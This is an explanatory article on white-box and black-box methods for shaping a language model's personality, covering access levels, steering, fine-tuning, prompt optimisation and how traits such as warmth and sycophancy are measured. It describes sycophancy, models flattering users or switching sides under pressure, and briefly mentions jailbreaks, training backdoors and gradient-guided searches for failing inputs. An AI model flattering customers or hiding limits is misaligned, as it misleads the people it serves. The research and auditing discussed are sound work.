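# White-box and black-box alignment of language models: what access to the weights changes for personality control

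## What separates white-box from black-box alignment?

White-box and black-box alignment are two approaches to making a large language model behave as people want. A large language model is a program that continues text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. With a black-box method, a developer needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and works by writing instructions or by checking and selecting responses. A white-box method requires reading or changing the model's internals, either the numbers set by training or the signals that pass through the model as it runs. The terms come from software testing, where black-box testers run a program without seeing its code and white-box testers can read the code.

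Alignment can target a model's personality, meaning a stable pattern in how it responds across many situations, such as a habit of agreeing with the user or warning about risks. The term does not imply that the model has an inner life. Developers care about personality for practical reasons. For example, Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022), in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, suggested that a friendly model may suit customer service and a more formal one professional training.

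The methods a developer can use depend on who holds the model. Some companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Others keep their models closed-weight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses this term for models that outsiders can reach only through an API (application programming interface, a channel for sending requests to the company's servers) or similar means. A business that rents a closed-weight model can use black-box methods and whatever else the owner offers.

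Suppose a software company wants a support assistant that is warm but candid. These traits can conflict, because the easiest way to sound warm is to agree. A customer with a team of twelve asks whether the Basic plan, which allows up to five users, will be enough. A flattering assistant would call Basic a great choice for a growing team. A warm and candid one would thank the customer for asking before paying and explain that a team of twelve needs the larger plan.

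### One reply as a draw from a distribution

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Write x for all the text the model receives before it answers, y for the reply, and θ for the weights, the numbers learned in training that fix how the model turns input text into output probabilities. The model assigns every possible reply a probability, p(y | x; θ), and it does so one token at a time:

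p(y | x; θ) = p(y₁ | x; θ) × p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂; θ) × …

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software samples one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Because of this sampling, the same question can produce a candid answer on one run and a flattering answer on another. Changing a model's personality means shifting probability from one set of replies to another across a wide range of prompts x.

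The input x usually begins with a system prompt, which is text a developer provides to set the model's role and manner. It also includes the customer's question, the earlier turns, and any documents the developer supplies. Current models accept long inputs. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000.

Activations are the temporary values a model computes between input and output as it processes a text. They differ for every text, while the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Each of the model's layers takes a long list of numbers for every token, uses the weights to transform it, and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and a fixed formula converts the logits to probabilities.

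Training sets the weights θ in two phases. In pretraining, the developer adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. It commonly includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and preference alignment. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines preference alignment as using a model with weights θ to produce a new model, with weights θ′, whose replies rank higher by human preference. The support company rents a model that has already gone through both phases. That model already has a manner, perhaps an over-agreeable one, which the company wants to shift.

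### Four places to intervene

Given this formula, an alignment method can change four things: the input x, the intermediate activations, the weights θ, and the output y after the model generates it.

The company can change the input by writing a system prompt that tells the assistant to be friendly and to say plainly when a plan does not fit. It can also add a few sample conversations (few-shot prompting). The weights θ stay the same, and the reply now comes from p(y | x′; θ), where x′ is the longer input. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as simple and usable on both open and closed models. It also lists drawbacks. Instructions and examples take up context, very long inputs can make the meaning drift, and a handful of examples may not generalise to different situations.

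At the activations, the company can add a vector that strengthens or weakens a trait while the model generates its reply. This is activation steering. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, write the operation as

h ← h + αr,

where h is the activation at some layer and token, r is the steering vector for a trait, and α sets the strength. For the support assistant, r could be the average difference between activations recorded on candid replies and on flattering ones. The strength has a ceiling. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, Frising and Balcells found that the text degraded into gibberish once α went beyond 0.4 in either direction.

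Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an already trained model further. The company collects conversations in which the assistant is both warm and candid and trains the model on them, either by direct imitation or with algorithms such as PPO, which uses reinforcement learning, and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The fine-tuned model is p(y | x; θ′), where θ′ denotes the new weights. It should now be warm and candid even when the customer's question comes without a system prompt.

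The last place is the output. The company's software can request several drafts and send the best, block a draft that fails a check, or pass it to a second model for rewriting. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *BBox-Adapter*, express the ideal form of such selection as a reweighting of the original model:

p_new(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(g(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here g is a score from a small separate model, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the rented model gives only two replies, a flattering one with probability 0.8 and a candid one with probability 0.2. If g scores them 0 and 2, the candid reply's share rises from 0.20 to about 0.65, although the rented model itself has not changed. Z takes too much computation to calculate for real text, so Sun and colleagues approximate the formula. The large model proposes several next sentences, the small one (0.1 to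 0.3 billion weights, also called parameters) scores them, and the large model continues only the best-scoring drafts. If the original model gives a reply zero probability, no score can raise it.

Pan and colleagues sort training-free methods by whether they act before, during or after text generation. The "during" group includes both steering and methods that adjust the probabilities of individual tokens. This grouping makes sense for an engineer following the order of operations, but it obscures a difference in access. Adjusting token probabilities can require only the numbers from the model's last step, whereas steering requires access to its internal layers.

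### What each level of access permits

A company with only text access chooses the input x and receives the reply y. It can then use or change the finished reply however it likes.

With access to output probabilities, a developer also sees how likely each token was, usually as a logarithm ("logprob"). This mainly improves measurement. Suppose a new system prompt cuts the chance that a reply opens with praise for the customer's choice to 0.1. Estimating that figure from text alone, with a standard error of three percentage points, would take a hundred replies, but a developer with probabilities can often get it from one request. A developer who can also alter the next-token distribution before each draw can favour or suppress single tokens, whereas one with only text access has to work with whole passages.

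This level of access has been unstable for closed models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced logprobs for Google's Gemini models and described the model's reasoning as "no longer a black box". A year later, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the newest versions returned none (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), and a reply said that their absence from the 3.x models was intended. According to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reasoning models do not support the feature, although one contributor still obtained some values from GPT-5.1. Logprobs also carry a risk for a model's owner, because outsiders can use them to work out details of its size and architecture, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous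 Capability Evaluations*.

A fine-tuning service gives a different kind of partial access. The customer uploads example conversations, the provider trains the model on them, and the customer then sends requests to the altered model. Sun and colleagues complain that the process is largely opaque because the customer can adjust only a few settings, such as the number of passes over the data, and often does not learn which layers the provider trained, let alone see the weights.

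Full access means having the model's weights. The developer can then run the model on its own machines, record and edit activations, choose any training objective, and change each token's probability before sampling.

| Level of access | Input | Activations | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | System prompt, examples, supplied documents | No | No | Select, block or rewrite replies |
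| Output probabilities | As above, with exact readings of how a prompt shifts the odds | No | No | As above; also reweight tokens if the software allows changes before each draw |
| Fine-tuning service | As with text only | No | Yes, through uploaded examples, without seeing the weights | As with text only |
| Full weights | All of the above, plus prompt search guided by the model's gradients | Read and edit | Any data and any training objective | All of the above, token by token |

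Gradients, listed in the last row, measure how a small change in one number inside the model would change its output. Training relies on them, and so do the strongest automated searches for inputs that make a model misbehave.

A row in the table doesn't always include the access listed in the row above it. For example, a customer of a fine-tuning service can change the weights but may not receive probabilities. Access to activations is the sharpest dividing line, since only the bottom row provides it.

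### Why the labels are untidy

Researchers use "white-box" and "black-box" to describe at least three things: a method, a model, and a person's access. Zhu, Yang and Zhang (2024) apply the labels to methods in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*. They matched language models to individual people's questionnaire answers, and their results table lists few-shot prompting as black-box and PPO and DPO training as white-box. They ran all of these on the same downloadable Llama-3 models, so the labels describe the access a method requires rather than the access the researchers had. Karra and colleagues apply the labels to models, defining a white-box model as one whose parameters users can access and modify, in contrast to ChatGPT.

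A method can be white-box without changing the model's weights. Zhu and colleagues classify their steering method, Personality Activation Search, as white-box, although it leaves every weight unchanged and stores only about 1,000 extra numbers. It qualifies because applying it requires access to the model's activations.

The literature variously classifies fine-tuning services as black-box, grey-box or "de facto white-box" access. Sun and colleagues and *HYDRA* (2024), a paper on personalising closed models, describe them as a way to adapt black-box models. Charnock and colleagues list fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which shares an author, Stephen Casper, with the Charnock paper, excludes fine-tuning from ordinary grey-box access. It requires at least "de facto white-box" access,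 which lets an outsider run any procedure on a model through an interface but not copy its parameters. The papers agree on what the services do, but the label depends on whether one considers that the customer can't see the weights or that the weights have changed.

Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a commercial training service for open-weight models. The customer writes the training loop and the loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors during training), while the company runs the processors and stores the results. Charnock and colleagues count a custom loss function as white-box access, so by their definition a Tinker customer has white-box access without owning a machine that could hold the model.

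A second source of confusion is that the auditing papers mostly cover what an outsider may view, while the adaptation papers cover what a developer may change. Charnock and colleagues classify viewing activations as grey-box access and changing them as white-box access. An auditor who can view activations may be able to detect that the support assistant is about to flatter the user, but a developer has to change something to stop it.

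Some definitions of access cover more than the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a framework for investigating AI incidents, defines grey-box access as having the deployment records, such as logs, system prompts and traces of the tools the model used, without the weights. The support company would have grey-box access under that definition but black-box access under Sun and colleagues' definition. Definitions also differ on training data. The forensic framework counts it as part of white-box access, Casper and colleagues put it in a separate category called "outside-the-box", and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes white-box access as typically excluding it.

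For personality control, it is most useful to classify a method by the least access it requires. Prompting and reply selection are then black-box methods, even when used on a downloaded model, while steering and fine-tuning are white-box methods. "Grey-box" describes a customer's partial access, through output probabilities or a fine-tuning service. A fine-tuning service therefore carries out a white-box method for a customer who has only grey-box access.

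### What a method can guarantee

Knowing where a method acts does not settle how far anyone can rely on it. Claims about later behaviour come in three strengths.

A guarantee by construction follows from how the system is built, whatever the weights are. Suppose the company's software searches each draft for the name of a plan and, when it finds one, appends that plan's user limit from a database. Every reply that names a plan then states the limit, for any customer and any question. The guarantee is strong, but it covers only a string of characters. A reply can state the limit and still mislead, and string matching can't detect candour. If the company uses another model to judge candour, it can guarantee that every reply has passed the judge, but the judge will sometimes be wrong. Similarly, steering software certainly adds the vector, but the effect on behaviour has to be measured, and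 Frising and Balcells found that additional context in the prompt could easily override the steering.

A guarantee on average means that the probability of a bad reply is at most some small ε when inputs come from a stated distribution D. Testing can support such a guarantee. If the company randomly samples 3,000 of last month's customer conversations and finds no reply that hides a product's limits, it can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate on such questions is below about 0.1 percent. At 100,000 conversations a month, that could still mean up to about a hundred failures. The estimate no longer applies if the questions change, for instance when the company starts selling to hospitals.

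Under a worst-case guarantee, the probability of a bad reply is at most ε for every input in some set, including the one an adversary would choose. This is much harder to establish than a low average failure rate, because an average can hide an input that fails every time. If one question in a million reliably makes the assistant flatter the user, the average barely changes, but a user who finds that question can keep asking it. Testers cannot rule out such questions by trying every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ inputs of just twenty tokens. Casper and colleagues argue on these grounds that input-output testing is unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training). White-box access makes the search for failures more powerful because gradients can guide it. If a stronger search finds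 no failures, that is better evidence that the guarantee holds, but it is still not a proof for all inputs.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box evidence as the minimum any audit should have, because it shows what the system in use actually does. Inspecting weights supports conclusions about customers' experience only if the deployed product runs those weights with the same system prompt and filters.

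For all three strengths of guarantee, how long the guarantee lasts is a separate question. A system prompt acts only while it remains in the input, steering only while the software keeps adding the vector, and an output check only while it runs. Fine-tuned weights need no such upkeep, but a customer of a fine-tuning service can use them only as long as the provider keeps them available. According to its retirement schedule, OpenAI plans to stop allowing new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027, and it shuts down fine-tuned versions together with their base model. A company's support assistant fine-tuned on GPT-4.1 would stop working on January 14, 2027. The company could reuse its system prompt word for word on the replacement model, but that model has a different θ, so the company would have to measure the failure rate again.

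## How is a model's personality measured?

To check the support assistant's manner after a change of model, the company needs to turn text into numbers. Researchers mainly use four methods: personality questionnaires that the model answers, grades that a second model gives to the first model's replies, trained classifiers, and forced choices between traits. All four can work from text alone, so a customer who rents a closed model can use them.

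### Questionnaires

Most of the questionnaires come from human psychology and follow the Big Five, which describes personality by openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) describes a common one, the IPIP-NEO, which has 300 statements, 60 for each trait. The model rates how accurately each statement describes it, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate), and the score for each trait is an average based only on these ratings. Agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the neuroticism score. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, so the scorer subtracts its rating from 6 before averaging.

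Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) make the best case for questionnaires in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, which tested 18 models. For each statement in the questionnaire, they took the most likely of the five possible answers, which requires access to output probabilities. They repeated the test with 1,250 prompts, combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the scale. The average correlation with scores from a second, shorter Big Five questionnaire was 0.90 for GPT-4o, 0.59 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, and about zero for Llama 2 models without instruction training. However, every prompt told the model to match one of the biographies. The correlations therefore show that a model can play a described person consistently across two questionnaires, but not that it has a stable personality of its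 own.

A questionnaire misleads when a model favours one end of the scale regardless of the statement. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate this bias from the trait by writing each answer x as

x = m + k(t − m) + b + noise.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, t is the trait, and b is the bias towards high or low numbers. The sign k is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. If F is the average answer to ordinary items and R the average answer to reverse-keyed items, then

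t = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m.

If a model answers 4 to every item, its F and R are both 4, so its estimated trait is a neutral 3 and its bias is 1. The same model would score 4 and look anxious on a questionnaire with only ordinary neuroticism items, but would score 2 and look calm on one with only reverse-keyed items.

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 models and compared the results with answers from 20,993 people. Depending on the trait, bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent between people. Five models gave the same number for every item. The ten proprietary models had less bias than the open ones, but still more than the average person. Bias also inflated internal consistency, a standard measure of how well items meant to measure the same trait correlate. Across 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks,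 models looked more consistent when there were fewer reverse-keyed items, with a correlation of −0.95.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested 244 models in *Personality Without Persons?* and found that differences between the models explained only 3 percent of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92.

Both results concern comparisons between models. Comparing one model before and after a change is more reliable, because a bias that is the same both times cancels out. But a prompt that asks for agreeableness may make the model agree with more statements of every kind, so this comparison also needs a balance of ordinary and reverse-keyed items.

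### How stable the answers are

Small changes in the wording of a personality test can change a model's score. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) found that three equivalent ways of asking the same questions gave significantly different trait scores for the same model. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) measures this sensitivity as the share of items whose answer changes across three prompt templates.

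The order of the answer options also matters. In *LMLPA* (2024), GPT-4-Turbo answered a question about whether it writes disrespectful text with "never" in one run and "always" in another, after the researchers reversed the list of answer words. They found that its full sentences generally kept the same meaning, and corrected the score by hand. Software that read only the keyword would have scored the two answers as opposites.

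In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) collected more than two million responses to the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a 27-item test of traits such as narcissism. They shuffled the questions into 250 different orders. In most experiments they set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that any differences came from the shuffling. Even models above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations over 0.3 on the five-point scale. An answer that is 4 in nine runs and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. With that much variation, a single run is enough to distinguish a cold assistant from a warm one, but not to reliably detect a shift of a tenth of a point.

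Attempts to make models' answers more consistent helped little. Tosato and colleagues rewrote items to suit language models, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers varied about as much as before. Letting models reason before answering increased the variation. Keeping earlier questions in the conversation made the four models above 50 billion parameters more consistent and the 19 smaller ones less consistent. This is a problem for research on personality control, which relies heavily on small models.

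*PTCBENCH* (2026) found that personality scores varied very little over five trials under neutral conditions but shifted when the prompt described a particular location or event. The shifts were largest in AutoGen, a framework for building agents out of language models. A company that tests its assistant with an empty prompt may therefore get a reproducible score that does not apply to a conversation with an angry customer.

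### Self-report and behaviour

Even a perfectly stable questionnaire would measure only how a model describes itself (its self-report). *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the self-reports of 12 instruction-tuned models with their behaviour on tasks adapted from psychology. The tasks covered risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy, which is undue agreement with the user. To test sycophancy, the researchers asked each model to answer a moral dilemma with no correct answer. They then presented the dilemma again with a conflicting opinion from the user and recorded whether the model switched sides.

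Only about 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction found in human studies, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82 percent of its links running in that direction.

Han and colleagues then prompted the models to be agreeable and used regression to test how well each score distinguished prompted from unprompted runs. Self-reported agreeableness distinguished them clearly, with a coefficient of 3.95, but sycophancy barely did, with a coefficient of 0.03 (p = 0.67). Across three styles of persona prompt, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 and some of the effects were significant, so the prompts had a small and inconsistent influence on behaviour.

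The gap between self-ratings and observer ratings can also widen during a conversation. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing a strongly marked persona rated themselves almost the same at turn 18 as at turn 6, with an average change of +0.20. Observer ratings of these personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt format.

This example, with invented numbers, illustrates why the gap matters for claims about control. The support company adds "You are warm, kind and cooperative" to its system prompt. It then gives the model an agreeableness questionnaire with half the items reverse-keyed, and sends it 200 messages in which a customer is mistaken, for example by believing that the Basic plan covers a team of twelve.

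| Measurement (invented numbers) | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness score | 3.6 (F = 3.6, R = 2.4) | 4.8 (F = 4.8, R = 1.2) | The prompt changes how the model rates itself |
| Mistaken customers contradicted | 150 of 200 | 148 of 200 | The prompt makes no large difference to how often the model contradicts customers |

The bias b is zero in both conditions, so the higher score does not come from agreeing with every statement. The contradiction rate fell by one percentage point, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 8.5 points, so a small change remains possible. The company could not conclude from the questionnaire alone that it had made the assistant more agreeable to customers, or from the second test alone that the prompt had no effect. It wanted both warmth and candour, and the second row is encouraging about candour. Someone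 has to grade the replies to find out whether they became warmer.

Some published claims of control rest on questionnaires. Zhu and colleagues score personality alignment by the average distance between a model's questionnaire answers and a particular person's. They fit their method to the person's answers on the 120-item IPIP-NEO and test it on the 300-item version, which includes the same 120 items, so a good result may partly reflect repeated questions. The score measures how well the model predicts questionnaire answers, so a claim about how it treats customers would need separate evidence.

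### Judge models and classifiers

A judge model is a second language model that labels or grades a reply according to written instructions. It makes grading thousands of open-ended replies practical, but the results depend on how the judge interprets the instructions.

Judges are most dependable when the task is narrow. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice and has two options. In one, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes and the user has not checked their savings. Each of 25 models responded to every situation 20 times in its own words, and the judge only had to decide which option the reply recommended. The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen verdicts and agreed with all of them, which is compatible with an error rate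 of up to about 3 percent.

All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness. Yet in situations where human raters were divided, most models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. These recommendations may not match what a deployed assistant would say, because the researchers told the models to commit to one option and an assistant might hedge. Recommending a rash purchase also differs from acting rashly, although Taubenfeld and colleagues partly addressed this by rewording the self-report statements to be about advice.

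Judging quality leaves more room for error than matching a reply to an option. A judge comparing two replies may pick one because it comes first. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare replies for coherence and kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped. But swapping cannot remove a judge's bias toward a particular style. In their study, one model, GLM 4.5 Air, both wrote the example replies used to train personas and judged the results. The researchers warn of bias and circularity, and recommend adding human raters and other judges.

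Some studies measure personality with a classifier, a model that assigns text to fixed categories. Karra and colleagues used one already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so it needed no personality-labelled examples. They paired a text with a hypothesis such as "This post reflects a high level of openness" and turned the resulting probabilities into a trait score. Maiya and colleagues instead trained a small text model, ModernBERT, to recognise eleven personas, including a sarcastic and a poetic one. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of each persona's replies that the classifier finds with the share of its labels that are correct.

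High F1 means the personas are easy to tell apart. The classifier must assign one of the eleven personas even when a reply has no marked persona, and it can identify the right one from surface cues such as rhyme. A classifier for warmth could learn to count exclamation marks, and would then score a gushing assistant higher than a considerate one.

### Forced choices between traits

Maiya and colleagues also designed a test that avoids self-description. A system prompt names two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells the model to adopt one without revealing which. The model then replies to an ordinary user request, and a judge decides which trait it adopted. The researchers collected 25,000 of these judgments and converted them into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If traits A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected probability that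 the model chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A trait that is 200 points ahead should win about 76 percent of the time. After each choice, the winning trait gains points and the losing trait loses points, with larger changes when the result was unexpected.

Elo scores are relative, so the score for "supportive" can rise because the model has started choosing competing traits less often. The scores also describe only choices that a prompt offers. An assistant might choose "candid" over "flattering" whenever a prompt offers both, and still flatter customers when no prompt mentions either. The wording of the instruction could also affect the results, so the researchers repeated the test with three versions, which asked the model for the trait it would most like to adopt, the trait that felt most like itself, or a random trait.

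### Why a trait score needs other scores beside it

All of these instruments can give a high trait score to a useless reply. Maiya and colleagues show an answer about vaccines that Llama 3.1 8B produced under activation steering. It is unmistakably sarcastic but barely readable, because it consists largely of capital letters and very long hyphenated phrases.

A trait score needs checks for relevance and accuracy as well as coherence, because a judge asked only about warmth could give full marks to a reply that is irrelevant or wrong. If the customer with a team of twelve asks about the Basic plan, which allows five users, the reply "How wonderful that your team is growing!" is warm and coherent but irrelevant. "Thank you for checking first. Basic allows fifteen users" is warm, coherent and relevant, but it gives the wrong limit.

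Low accuracy can also be a sign that a trait measurement is unreliable. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) examined models answering multiple-choice questions under persona prompts. Settings that gave unstable results also had substantially lower accuracy, and changing the setting could lead to entirely different conclusions about the personas.

Checks of coherence, relevance and accuracy matter most when comparing methods with an adjustable strength, such as steering, because a setting that raises the trait score can also make the text worse. Such methods can be compared fairly by adjusting each one until their outputs score equally on these measures, then testing which method changes the trait more.

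## How far can prompts alone set a personality?

The support company would probably begin with a system prompt, because it can write one in an afternoon and measure the result the same day. Most developers do the same. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts from products such as ChatGPT and Claude and from chatbots that individual users built. More than 90 percent of the prompts gave the model a role or an identity.

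### How text in the input changes a reply

A system prompt leaves the weights θ as they are and acts through attention, the step in each layer that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. For each earlier token j, the model computes a relevance score s_j and converts the scores into shares:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

The layer then adds up information from the earlier tokens, weighted by their shares. An instruction such as "say plainly when a plan does not fit" can therefore change the activations behind every token of the reply, as long as the instruction's tokens receive a share.

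The attention shares add up to one, so the more the rest of the conversation receives, the less is left for an instruction. If every token had the same score, a system prompt of 50 tokens would receive 5 percent of the attention in a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 0.2 percent in one of 25,000. Real scores are far from equal, and post-training can teach a model to score instructions highly, so models differ in how quickly a prompt loses its influence.

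The simplest personality prompts list adjectives. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* drew on 104 pairs of opposites, such as "thrifty" and "extravagant", and put "extremely" before each word. A prompt for low conscientiousness began "I'm extremely unsure, extremely messy, extremely irresponsible". Prompts for low, medium and high levels of a trait moved questionnaire scores towards 1, 3 and 5. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, models given prompts with a short explanation of the trait scored 85.2 out of 100 on average, from 73.3 for Llama 2 7B to 95.2 for GPT-4. Both tests had fixed answer options, so the results show that models can answer in character when the options make the trait obvious.

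Few-shot examples show a model the desired manner instead of describing it, and they matter most for models without post-training. *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (Singla, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL, an expert-written prompt with three worked examples, on the pretrained version of Mistral 7B. The model's average score for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and engagement rose from 2.10 to 3.56 out of 5. The instruction-trained version scored 3.66 with a basic prompt.

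A third approach has a language model write the personality description. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, call it Personality Prompting, or P². It expands the name of a trait into words that psychologists associate with it, such as "talkative" and "energetic" for extraversion. A language model then turns those words into a description of how such a person thinks, feels and acts, which goes before each question. *SAC* (2025) applied the same steps to sixteen narrower traits. Its description for the trait of complexity opens "You have a complex and nuanced understanding of the world." P² treats a trait as either present or absent, so it can't specify a degree such as "slightly warmer". Jiang and colleagues argue that the original model already had the personality without expressing it. On that view, a prompt selects among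 patterns that training put into the weights.

Prompting for one trait also shifts the others. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prompted two open models for each Big Five trait and gave them a 50-item questionnaire. In Llama 3.1 8B, the prompted trait rose by an average of 1.10 points on the five-point scale, while each of the other four moved by an average of 0.46. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 0.88 and 0.53. The conscientiousness prompt moved Llama's other traits (0.63) more than conscientiousness itself (0.3).

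The effect also depends on where the model starts. Llama's agreeableness could rise only from 4.7 to 4.9, whereas its neuroticism rose from 2.0 to 4.5. When a judge model rated free text instead of questionnaire answers, the order of the two models reversed, and Qwen3 rose by an average of 1.00 compared with 0.36 for Llama. A company that chooses a model by how much prompts change its questionnaire scores could therefore pick the one whose writing changes less.

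### Searching for a better prompt

Writing prompts by hand is trial and error, and software can take over much of it. In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (BPO), Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to rewrite each user's message before it reaches the main model. They built this rewriter in three steps.

1. They collected about 14,000 prompts from four public datasets, each with a response that people or an AI judge had preferred and one they had rejected.
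2. ChatGPT compared the two responses and rewrote the prompt to ask explicitly for whatever had made the preferred one better.
3. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on the pairs of original and rewritten prompts, so that it learned to produce the second from the first.

BPO trains only the prompt rewriter and doesn't change the main model's weights, so it works with models available only through an API. It also works across different models because the rewriter was trained on responses from many models.

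Cheng and colleagues reported win-rate gains of 22 percentage points for ChatGPT and 10 for GPT-4, in the versions of 2023. Each gain is the share of wins minus the share of losses when GPT-4 judged replies to the rewritten prompts against replies to the originals. ChatGPT gained 13 to 29 points across four sets of test questions. GPT-4's average comes mainly from one set, where it gained 28 points; on the other three it gained 2 to 6. Rewriting could also make up for smaller model size. Llama 2 13B, given prompts rewritten by BPO, beat the 70B version given the original prompts by 12 points, although the 7B version with BPO still lost to the 70B by 7.

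These are measures of general preference, and Cheng and colleagues note that BPO makes replies to open-ended questions more comprehensive. A support company that wants short, candid answers would need to train its rewriter on different comparisons and check that it never changes what a customer asked. Cheng and colleagues built BPO for single replies and left longer conversations for future work.

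Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization (DRPO), by Singla and colleagues, searches for one standing prompt instead of rewriting every message. An evaluator scores replies from the model that needs the prompt, and an optimizer proposes revisions to the prompt. Language models can fill all three roles.

The search begins with the few-shot examples. For each example question, the evaluator chooses the criteria that matter from a list, adds new ones if necessary, scores the current answer on each and takes the average:

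R(y) = (1/|C|) Σ r_c(y), summed over the criteria c in C.

It also writes feedback, which the optimizer uses to revise the answer. At each step, the software keeps several of the best versions and develops them further. This procedure, called beam search, lowers the risk that one bad revision ends the search.

The second stage applies the same loop to the system prompt, starting from "You are a helpful assistant." The software draws a test question and adds the most similar optimized examples, and the model answers. Suppose the question is whether the Basic plan suits a team of twelve. The evaluator might select accuracy, warmth and candour as criteria and score the reply 5, 5 and 2, for an average of 4. Its feedback would be that the reply gives the five-user limit but doesn't say the plan is too small. The optimizer might then add a line telling the assistant to state whether a plan fits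 before describing it. The criteria change with the question, so the search can penalise missing candour here and out-of-date information in an answer about the news.

On the same five-quality benchmark, DRPO raised pretrained Mistral 7B to 4.06 and pretrained Llama 2 70B to 4.23, above the 3.66 and 4.07 that their post-trained versions scored with basic prompts. Singla and colleagues conclude that optimized prompts let base models outperform tuned ones, but pretrained Llama 3 8B reached 3.88 with DRPO, below the 4.07 of its instruction-trained version. DRPO also improved post-trained models. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 4.14 to 4.55, and its score for engagement, the quality closest to personality, rose by a full point.

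Any such search optimizes for whatever the evaluator rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. A DRPO system prompt is also tailored to one model, so the company would have to repeat the search when its provider retires that model. *Align-Pro* (Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) splits the gap between prompt rewriting and ideal fine-tuning into a part that depends on the rewriter and a part determined by the frozen model, and better searching can reduce only the first.

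### What a role prompt assigns

Many system prompts name an occupation and leave the model to infer the manner that goes with it. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tested how strongly the role shows in the replies. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to play six roles, including a mergers lawyer, a professor of corporate law, a cashier and an athlete. In each role, the models answered the same 90 questions, 15 from the role's own field and 75 from the other roles' fields. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it expressed the role, and an answer counted as a success only if it scored 3 and was coherent.

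With role prompts, Qwen succeeded on 80 percent of the questions in the role's field and about 26 percent of the others. In a second test, the judge guessed the role from the answer and was right for 94 percent of answers inside the field and 26 percent of those outside it. Random guessing would be right 17 percent of the time. A lawyer prompt therefore changed legal answers a lot but most other answers only slightly.

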